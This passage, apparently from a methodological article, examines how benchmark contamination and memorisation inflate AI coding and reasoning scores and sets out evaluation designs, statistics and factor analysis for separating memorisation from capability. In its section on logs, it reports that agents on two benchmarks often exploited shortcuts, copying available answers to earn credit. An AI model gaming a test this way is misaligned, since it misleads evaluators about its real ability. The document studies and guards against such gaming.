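| What changed | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue text | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
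| Order within files | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code around the bug | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

With all four changes, the models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. The score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it attempted only the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of memorisation. Its loss on the full benchmark would probably be smaller.

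New names caused most of the loss in score, and all of it for DeepSeek. The effects of the other changes are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The paper reports significance tests but not margins of error. A single score near 45% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about four points, although comparing the same tasks before and after the changes reduces the noise. The losses from new names alone and from all four changes together are statistically significant for all three models in the table. For GPT-5.1, none of the other changes had a significant effect.

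The agents also took more actions per task in the disguised repositories, 76% more for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% more for DeepSeek. Over 80% of the extra actions went to navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent in the original repository searched for a familiar method name, found the right file almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it listed directories, read tests and configuration files, and took 217 actions to produce the same patch. The limit was 250 actions, so agents may have lost some points on tasks they would have finished with a higher limit.

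### Is the disguised task harder for everyone?

As with renamed tools, part of the loss may come from names that are harder to interpret. "QuerySet" tells any programmer that the class has something to do with queries, and "LedgerSuite" doesn't. A model may also never have learned enough to handle a variant, as Djiré, Barr and colleagues note in *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), which measures how eight open models react to small changes in coding problems. (They also found that the models were less sensitive to changes in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs that researchers often suspect of leaking into training data, than to changes in other repair benchmarks. Suspected exposure doesn't always come with signs of memorisation.)

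Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which the model can't have memorised. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the rewriting. Comparing the change in score on the two sets of tasks, a design called difference-in-differences, suggests that rewriting does not in itself make tasks unsolvable, and that the score on SWE-bench Verified fell because rewriting made the tasks less familiar to the model.

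The check on newer tasks is weak because it covers one model and few successes. On SWE-bench Verified, rewriting reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have left it with 14 or 15 solved instead of 19, a difference that chance could easily hide.

The number of actions the agent took may be better evidence. Rewriting increased it by only 8% on the newer tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If the new names were simply confusing, the two increases should have been similar. Even the 8% may partly reflect a loss of familiarity, because some of the newer tasks come from well-known projects, where Chen and colleagues saw larger increases.

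### What survives the rewriting

The models kept most of their successes: 92% for DeepSeek, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 76% for GPT-5.4-mini. Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues questioned each model about the tasks, revealing the issue piece by piece. They found clear signs of memory in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% a model recalled part of the actual patch or the tests. Those shares are much larger than the loss in score, as one would expect if models remember many tasks they could solve anyway.

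Some of the score that survives may still come from memory. The rewritten issue describes the same bug, so a model may recognise it and recall how someone solved it. An agent that remembers the solution was to stop early when the password is missing can write that fix whatever names the code uses. The third and fourth levels also changed only the files or code that the gold patch touches, so everything else kept the order and style the model might remember.

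Some of the points an agent loses when the repositories are disguised had come from general knowledge of a project, such as where Django defines its database fields, rather than from memorised answers. That knowledge would help a company that wants an agent to work on Django, but not one with a private repository. For the second company, the score on disguised repositories is the better guide, though it may still be too high.

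These four models are also not the strongest available. DeepSeek had the highest original score in the table, and its score fell the least, partly because it explored more when the names were unfamiliar. If stronger models generally lose less, the scores of the best current models may fall even less, but four models are too few to establish that pattern.

### New benchmarks and a second audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the tasks often require changes to several files. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

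OpenAI withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July, after an audit of Pro led it to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

Some faults make a task too hard, as when its tests demand an unstated detail, and others make it too easy, as when an incomplete fix can pass. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were weak, or through lucky guesses, memory or looking up the fix.

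In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a corrected version. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. Agents can now access only their own model over the network. The best of the 11 systems tested, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest solves 87.2%.

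Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the new version does not deal with memory from training, because the projects and their fixes are public and older than the models. The repairs offer some indirect evidence about it. One task required the agent to list a Mac application as "Sample", but the instruction seemed to ask for the name unchanged, so agents wrote "Sample.app" and failed. A model that remembered the original fix could have passed, as GPT-5.2 did with edit_only, but no system solved the task until the instruction mentioned the ".app" ending. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any configuration the researchers tried on the old version. On those 18, the agents either didn't remember the missing details or didn't use them. But the researchers had looked for faulty tasks partly among the agents' failures, so these tasks are not a fair sample of the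 benchmark.

Two other projects, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, continually collect new issues to try to avoid testing models on tasks they have trained on. The 110 newer tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiment came from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set. Models released before such tasks can't have memorised the fixes, but this safeguard is lost once the next generation of models trains on them. Chen and colleagues also note that these collections are smaller and cover fewer kinds of issue than the older benchmark.

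### Why a lower score elsewhere doesn't measure memory

When a model does well on SWE-bench Verified and badly on a newer benchmark, it is tempting to treat the difference as the part of the first score that came from memory. But the difference combines at least three things:

difference in scores = effect of memory + effect of difficulty + effect of grading

The gap between a model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro combines the effect of memory with the effects of other differences between the benchmarks. Pro's tasks are longer, so a model with no memory of either benchmark would probably score lower on Pro. Pro's faulty tests and instructions lowered scores further. After these were repaired, all the frontier systems solved 15 of the 27 tasks with corrected instructions, without needing any new ability.

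The difference between a model's scores on older and newer tasks could be a misleading measure of memorisation. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the newer SWE-rebench tasks, a difference of 29.5 points. Disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified lowered its score by only 11.2 points, leaving it 18 points above its SWE-rebench score. Some of that remaining gap may be due to memory that the disguise did not block, but the newer tasks may also just be harder.

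## Which comparisons can separate capability from memorisation?

To isolate the effect of memory on a score, an evaluator needs either a comparison in which only the usefulness of memory changes or a control that measures the effect of everything else, such as difficulty and grading. The table gives the prediction and underlying assumption for each of six designs.

| Design | If capability explains the score | If memory explains the score | Assumption | How the assumption fails |
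|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten interface or wording | The score barely changes | The score falls | The rewrite disables memory and adds no difficulty | A remembered answer still works, or the new names are confusing |
| Varied environment | The agent succeeds in most configurations | It succeeds only in familiar ones | All configurations are solvable and about equally hard | Some are impossible, or developers trained on the program that generates them |
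| Newer or private tasks | The score matches the old one | The score is lower | The tasks are unseen and as hard as the old ones | They are harder, or they have leaked |
| Equal training for all models | The leading model keeps its lead | The lead shrinks | Training evens out familiarity without teaching the ability itself | It does teach the ability, or some models need more of it |
| Planted contamination | Leaked and withheld tasks improve equally | Leaked tasks improve more | The planted dose resembles real contamination | The dose or the model is unlike the one of interest |
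| Log inspection | The log contains the work behind the answer | The answer appears without it | The log records whatever led to the answer | Recall may leave no trace |

Planted contamination measures how much memorisation can raise the score of a model that the researchers contaminated themselves. It can help show how far to trust the other designs, but not whether any other model relied on memory.

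### When a rewritten test is misleading

In the two-mechanism model, S = c + (1 − c)m, where c stands for capability and m for memory. A rewritten test adds two unknowns. Let d be the share of its capability that the agent loses because the rewritten tasks are harder, and let s be the share of m that survives the rewriting. The expected score on the rewritten test is then

R = c(1 − d) + [1 − c(1 − d)] × sm

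If rewriting removes all memory and adds no difficulty, s and d are both zero and R equals c. Surviving memory makes R too high, and added difficulty makes it too low. Here are some results for an agent with c = 0.40 and m = 0.50, which scores 0.70 on the original test:

| Memory that survives (s) | Capability lost (d) | Score on the rewritten test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.40 |
| Half | None | 0.55 |
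| None | 10% | 0.36 |
| Half | 10% | 0.52 |
| One eighth | 10% | 0.40 |

In the last row, the score equals c only because the two errors cancel. An evaluator who sees 0.40 can't tell this case from a perfect rewrite.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured both kinds of error. They took ten open models that three detection methods had found to be clean, trained them on the questions of five benchmarks, and tested 20 ways of rewriting the questions. Their two measures are

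fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after rewriting

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination

Low fidelity suggests that the rewrite changed the difficulty, and low resistance suggests that memory survived it. These are some of the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after a mild dose of contamination:

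| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Rewording, added context, extra choices and a new order | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Light rewriting preserved the questions but did little to counter memorisation, while heavier rewriting did more but often changed what was being asked. For example, one method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve meaning gave significantly better resistance to memorisation on all five benchmarks.

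### Subtracting a control

A control can correct for added difficulty. Suppose an agent's score falls from 0.70 to 0.40 after a rewrite, while the score of a control agent that has never seen the tasks falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The control has no memory to lose, so the rewrite must have cost it 10% of its capability. If the rewrite also costs the first agent 10% of its capability, and removes all of its memory, then

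0.9c = 0.40, so c ≈ 0.44

m = (0.70 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.46

Without the control, the evaluator would have estimated c at 0.40 and m at 0.50.

The control had no memory to begin with, so its scores can't show whether any of the first agent's memory survived. If a quarter of that memory had survived, the same four scores would imply a c of about 0.34.

Ordinary difference-in-differences subtracts points instead of using proportions:

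(0.70 − 0.40) − (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.25

This attributes 25 points of the original score to memory and leaves 0.45 for capability. The two methods nearly agree here, but they can differ a lot if the control is much weaker than the agent:

| Control's score before and after | c, subtracting points | c, using proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The weaker control also loses five points, but that is a quarter of its successes. If we compare proportional losses, memory accounts for only 17 points of the agent's score.

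The right method depends on how the rewrite lowers scores. If it makes five tasks in every hundred impossible, and both agents could previously solve them, each agent loses five points and subtraction is correct. If it makes both agents fail the same fraction of the tasks they could otherwise solve, proportions are correct. Two scores per agent aren't enough to tell these cases apart, although results for individual tasks may help. It is safer to choose a control whose score on the rewritten test is close to the agent's, because the two corrections give the same result when those scores are equal.

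It is hard to show that a control agent has not been trained on the benchmark. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that most models have no public figures on how much of a benchmark was in their training data, and that outsiders can't measure this without the data. Developers can check their own data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 agent training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check covers only the data the developers added, not the data the underlying model was already trained on.

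An evaluator can instead keep the same agent and use unexposed tasks as the control, as the experiment with disguised code repositories did with newer bug reports. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, do this for questions with short answers. They compare a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on new wordings of them, and write the gap as

Δ = τ + b

where τ is the effect of exposure and b is the gap that rewording alone would cause. To estimate b, they write private questions that no model can have seen and reword those too. The private questions may react differently to rewording, so the audit assumes only that the two values of b differ by no more than a stated amount, ρ, and widens the final interval by ρ at each end.

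In a simulation where the true difference was five points, nominal 95% intervals contained the correct answer only 44.5% of the time when ρ was set to zero. With ρ set to five points, they contained it almost every time but were about twice as wide.

Some audits have no unexposed control and rely on an argument about what a clean model would do. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model each delete parts of a question, reword it and add noise, and another copy answers from their combined output. In the baseline, a single copy passes on the full question. Song and colleagues argue that a clean model should not consistently do better with the damaged versions, so they interpret such gains as reactivated memory. But the noisy condition also uses more copies than the baseline, and the extra copies may contribute useful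 reasoning or restore details that a single copy leaves out. Running the same procedure on new questions would help separate these explanations.

### Planting the answers in training

The surest way to know what a model has seen is to train it on chosen problems. Opoku and Banahene took 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and trained four small open models on 100 of them. They tested each model on the wording it was trained on and on new wordings. The table gives the gain in percentage points relative to the 100 withheld problems, averaged over four training runs.

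| Model | Leaked wording | New wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

A test that compares scores on the old and new wording detects only the part of the leak's benefit that disappears when the wording changes. About 76% of the benefit carried over to the new wording (95% interval 50% to 113%). StableLM gained 18 points from the leak but scored slightly higher on the new wording than on the old, so this test would have found no sign of contamination.

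This gives a rough correction for surviving memory. If a rewrite adds no difficulty, then

points from memory = fall in score ÷ (1 − s)

A fall of 7 points implies that about 29 points of the original score came from memory if s is 0.76, but 14 points if s is 0.50. The interval for s includes 1, at which a rewrite would not lower the score at all, so a small fall puts no upper limit on the effect of memory. The four models had fewer than two billion parameters and received a concentrated dose, so the estimate of 0.76 can't be assumed to hold for a frontier agent.

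Other planted leaks had very different effects. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained even smaller models from scratch on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a competition maths test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. But on reworded problems the contaminated models scored almost zero, the same as the clean ones, so s was effectively zero.

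The difference may come from what the models could do beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could hardly do any competition maths, so they could recite a solution only when they saw the exact words that preceded it. Opoku and Banahene's models could already solve many school problems and may have recognised a familiar one in new words. If so, a capable model may be better at using its memory on a rewritten test, which would make rewriting a weaker check for the models people most want to test.

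Long tasks may limit verbatim recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found that contaminated models strayed from the memorised text more often in longer solutions when their output was sampled more randomly. With enough randomness, heavily contaminated models' scores fell by a factor of up to 40. An agent reciting a long trajectory might fail the same way, but one that remembers only the key step of a solution would have little to recite.

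The size of the gain also depends on the rest of the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on six reasoning benchmarks when its training data included three copies of them, and 42.5% when it trained on a similar amount of clean data. The same model averaged 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so a high score doesn't require a leak. *The Contamination Paradox* cites work by Bordt and colleagues in which contamination had little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of data, as frontier models are. Its explanation is that memorisation depends on a model's size and on how much remembering the test reduces its training error.

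An experiment that plants a leak needs controls and a check that the leak worked. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) compares each contaminated training run with a clean run of the same length, and its test includes withheld items to show whether the benefit of a leak spreads to them. Opoku and Banahene also checked that the leak had worked, and in one case it had not. They had trained a model on science questions followed by the letter of the correct option, but the test scored the text of each option. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, although the training error had dropped normally. After they replaced the letters with the answer text, the leak added 49 points on the original questions and 51 on reworded ones. The rewording had left the answer options unchanged, so a model that remembered the right option could still pick it. Rewording the options as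 well reduced the gain to 24 points.

### Giving every model the same training

To correct for differences in practice on a type of task, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K with this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, c₀ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important term is θ, the newer models' average lead after accounting for computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

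They then trained all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark.

To test the method, they gave this training to copies of the older models, which then led the originals by about as much as the newer models did. The lead disappeared when both the copies and the originals were trained further. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice.

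Researchers also tested whether newer models' lead on MMLU depended on the question format. MMLU lists the answers as lettered options, while ARC and HellaSwag normally have a model rate each answer as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, but a lead appeared when the researchers switched to lettered options. Changing MMLU to the continuation format removed the newer models' lead. Memory of the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so this is good evidence that the newer models were mainly better at multiple choice.

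The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 maths problems can teach a model maths. If the newer models led because they had already learned real mathematical skill, this training could have taught the older models the same skill and removed the lead. The result shows that differences in practice can explain the lead, but not that the lead came only from familiarity with the test.

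In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 with direct testing to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on the better model in about 88% of pairs instead of 76%. The authors say that this approach measures a model's potential after adaptation, and that direct testing is still useful for measuring its performance as deployed.

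Equal training requires suitable data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on different sets of 1,000 maths examples, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16%. They propose training on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then attempts each of the other questions many times and receives a reward when its answer matches the one it gave most often to that question.

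Specialised maths models led their common base model by an average of 27 points, but with this method the lead almost disappeared. Some models trained on a stronger model's reasoning kept an advantage. Overfitting to the test questions used in training does not seem to explain these results, because they were nearly the same on the half of the questions that the researchers had held back.

Equal training doesn't reliably remove a model's memory of individual test answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, further training on similar problems improved predictions of the test solutions in lightly contaminated models but worsened them in heavily contaminated ones. For agents, the equivalent would be to give every model the same number of practice attempts in the test environment, which an outside evaluator often can't do with a closed model.

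### What a log can show

Logs are most useful for finding answers that an agent obtained during the test. Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only if they have evidence that a shortcut was available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. They wouldn't apply the label if the agent opened a file of answers but never used them, or if it copied an answer and got no credit.

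Their system, HackDetect, gives a language model short extracts from the log, the submission and the grader's output. The model must cite the exact record for each claim, and software checks that the record exists. They applied it to 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of exploited shortcuts in 67.0% of Frontier Science's logs and in 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks. These figures cover two of the 15 benchmarks, so they don't describe agent benchmarks in general.

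Logs are weaker evidence of what a model remembered from training. AutoLab's sorting network was only a likely case of recall, because the agent might have done some of the work in reasoning the log omitted. Plausible work in a log doesn't rule out recall either, since the agent could have known the answer when it began.

Logs can also show that the agent never used the feature a comparison was meant to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task chosen to measure a tool's benefit, on which the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool. Renaming the tool would not have changed the score, so an evaluator who looked only at the score might have concluded that the agent coped well with new names.

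### How many tasks are enough?

Many of these comparisons look for differences of five or ten points, which can easily be smaller than the noise. When two scores are near 50% and come from separate sets of n tasks, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

The margin of error on the difference between two scores is 10 points with 200 tasks and 31 points with 20. Subtracting a control adds the noise of two more scores. In the example where scores fall by 30 and 5 points, the 25-point effect would have a margin of about 13 points with 200 separate tasks per score and 43 points with 20.

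Running both versions of each task reduces the noise because a hard task is usually hard in both versions. The tasks whose result stays the same then add almost nothing to the uncertainty. If the agent loses a tasks after the rewrite and gains g, then

fall in score = (a − g) ÷ n

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(a + g − (a − g)²/n) ÷ n

Suppose an agent solves 100 of 200 original tasks and 90 of the rewritten versions. If it lost 14 tasks and gained 4, its score fell 5 points with a margin of error of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it lost 55 and gained 45, the fall is still 5 points but the margin is 10, the same as without pairing the tasks.

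In Opoku and Banahene's audit of five models, pairing gave margins of error between 3.5 and 5.8 points on 200 GSM8K problems. A small control set can undo this precision. They simulated audits of 200 problems and gave the published wording an artificial ten-point advantage. Using the paired gap alone, they detected the advantage in 96% of the audits. The success rate fell to 5% when they also had to rule out a difference in difficulty using 60 control problems. Under the same requirement, it was 58% with 800 problems and 200 controls.

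For a single success rate based on a few attempts, the usual margin can be badly wrong. If an agent succeeds in all three of its attempts, the usual formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, because it estimates the noise from the observed rate. A Wilson interval instead includes every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For three successes in three attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests based on DigiWorld results and found that, with three attempts, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

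Repeated attempts at the same task are not a substitute for more tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 50 times, and all 50 attempts at a task have the same result. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of 3 points, but there are only 20 independent results, so the margin is about 22 points. DigiWorld is close to this extreme because an agent usually succeeds in either all or none of its attempts at a configuration.

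A hierarchical bootstrap handles this by imitating a new run of the whole test. For DigiWorld, the steps are:

1. Within each app, draw task templates at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. For each template drawn, draw configurations in the same way.
3. For each configuration drawn, draw from its recorded attempts in the same way.
4. Calculate the success rate for each app and average over the apps.
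5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, resampling only the attempts gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling all three levels raised it to 95%. For a paired comparison, the original and rewritten versions of a task should stay together in every resample.

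This procedure keeps the same 15 apps every time, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how the agent would do in a different app.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator could combine these designs as follows, with the number of tasks and the method of analysis fixed before seeing any results.

1. **Check the grader.** Run a known correct solution and an agent that does nothing. This removes impossible tasks and tasks that give credit for no work.
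2. **Run the original test.** Use at least 200 tasks if a difference of about five points matters, and fewer only if the expected effect is large. Keep the harness, budget and number of attempts the same in all later steps.
3. **Rewrite the same tasks.** Rename the tools as PIPE does, or change whatever else the agent might depend on. If the paired scores barely differ, this rules out a large dependence on the old form, but it doesn't rule out memory of the answers.
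4. **Run both versions on an unexposed control.** Choose one that scores about as well as the agent on the rewritten test. This rules out added difficulty as the whole explanation for a fall.
5. **Calibrate the rewrite.** Train an open model on half of the original tasks and check how much of its gain carries over to the rewritten ones. If most of it does, a small fall in step 3 is not reassuring.
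6. **Add new tasks in the same environment.** Use the control to check that they are as hard as the old ones. Good results rule out recall of particular solutions, including recall that survives rewriting.
7. **Change the environment.** Use different data, layouts and starting states, as DigiWorld does, and if possible a different application. This rules out skill that works only in one familiar setting.
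8. **Equalise practice when comparing models.** Give each model the same training on the type of task. If a lead survives, unequal practice is unlikely to explain it.
9. **Read the logs.** Look for copied answers, and confirm that the agent actually used whatever changed between versions. Rerun suspicious tasks with the shortcut blocked.

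## Can a general capability be recovered from many benchmarks together?

Rewriting tasks and finding unexposed controls require new experiments, often with access that outsiders don't have. Another proposal, which takes much less work, is to combine scores that are already public. Each benchmark has its own defects, such as leaked answers, faulty grading or an odd format. If these defects differ from one benchmark to the next, they should largely cancel out, and what the scores have in common would estimate general capability better than any one score.

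### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have reasoned this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, g, explains the pattern. Factor analysis looks for such quantities by describing each score as

score = average for the test + loading × factor + error

Each model has one value of the factor. Each test has one loading, which is how steeply its scores rise with the factor. The error is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. Here is an invented example with four models and three tests, whose loadings are 20, 10 and 10:

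| Model | Factor (f) | Maths (50 + 20f) | Coding (40 + 10f) | Shopping (60 + 10f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| B | −0.5 | 40 | 35 | 55 |
| C | 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| D | 1.5 | 80 | 55 | 75 |

Model C should score 65 on shopping but scores 80, perhaps because it practised in that shop. Someone who looked only at shopping would rank C above D. The factor ranks D first and treats C's extra 15 points as error. (A real analysis starts with only the scores and has to estimate everything else, which takes far more than four models.)

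Suppose C's developer had practised for all three tests, and gained 20 points in maths and 10 in each of the others. C would score 80, 55 and 75, exactly like D, and the analysis would give both models the same factor value with no error. Factor analysis can therefore correct for an unfair advantage on one test, but not for one spread across all the tests in proportion to their loadings.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

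Models that score well on one AI benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference makes it harder to claim that a maths benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

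Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the structure behind such correlations. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using each model's best result across reasoning settings. It fills in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are. It then uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

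The first component captures about half of the variation. All its weights are positive, and the main ones are similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI calls this component general capability.

The second component is only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gives positive weights to agent benchmarks such as OSWorld and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. Its five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude and its five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

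Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for a dominant first component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, developers improve many separate abilities because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

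That evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, and newer models may not show the same contrast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and leading results in computer use, two areas at opposite ends of the second component. One deep ability could explain both results, but so could a developer having enough money to train for each.

### Unrelated skills can produce a common factor

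A small calculation shows how well the contingent world can imitate the deep one. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, with one test for each. A model's score on each test is its developer's overall effort plus an independent amount of luck. If effort has a variance of 3 across models and luck has a variance of 1, the correlation between any two tests is

3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

and the first component captures

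(1 + 9 × 0.75) ÷ 10 = 77.5%

of the variation. Real data look much like this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper calls this strong evidence of a general capability factor, but ten unrelated skills and unequal budgets would give nearly the same figure.

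Psychologists have argued about this for a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single capacity that causes the regularity. In language models, the regularity could have several other causes. The models learn from overlapping internet text, later models tend to be better at everything, and laboratories optimise for known benchmarks, which are themselves designed with the models in mind.

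Zhu (2026) measured the effect of release date in *One Capability or Many?*, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points. Removing the trend does not give a purer measure of ability, because the trend includes real progress, but the remaining variation suggests that models from the same period differ in ways that a single ranking misses.

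These percentages also depend heavily on choices in the analysis. Zhu's 74.5% becomes 90.2% with one entry per base model and 94.5% with rank correlations. Krakauer reports that the first component fell from 92% of the variation in 2023–24 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, and interprets this as growing specialisation. But the 64% comes from only four models, and with four models the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

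A common factor within one kind of test has the same ambiguity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variation across 83 models, and 76.8% after controlling for fluid reasoning. It concludes that creativity is not just reasoning. But release date, model size and training effort could all produce a factor that remains after this control.

### The same scores with different factors

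Even the number of points each model earns from each factor is partly a matter of convention. Suppose two separate skills, planning (p) and knowledge (k), fully explain the scores on two tests:

test 1 = 6p + 4k

test 2 = 4p + 6k

Now define g = p + k and d = p − k. The same scores are

test 1 = 5g + d

test 2 = 5g − d

Someone who works with p and k will report two separate skills of similar importance. Someone who works with g and d will report a large general ability and a small contrast, much like general capability and Claudiness. Both predict every score identically, so no amount of such data can favour one over the other. In general, if L contains the loadings and F the factors, then

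LF = (LR)(R⁻¹F)

for any invertible matrix R. Statisticians call this choice rotation. Principal component analysis settles it by making the first component as large as possible, so a large first component is partly built into the method. Other methods prefer factors that each affect only a few tests.

The *ADELE technical blog* objects that these analyses use too few and too similar benchmarks, and that one to three factors can't account for how uneven language models' abilities are. It recommends defining a moderate number of capabilities in advance. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but their definitions depend on the researchers' theory of the tasks.

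### Adding model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to improve the factors by using each model's size. Scaling laws describe how performance improves as developers increase a model's parameters, data and computing power. Ordinary factor models ignore these laws, so their general factor may only reflect size. An existing method combines scaling laws with principal components, which have no error term, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the estimates of capability.

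Kearns's structured capabilities model has both parts. Size influences several capabilities, and capabilities influence scores:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp[−a(x − b)])

Here x is the sum of the model's capabilities, each multiplied by the test's loading on it, plus an error. The score from guessing is c, the test's difficulty is b, and a sets how steeply scores rise.

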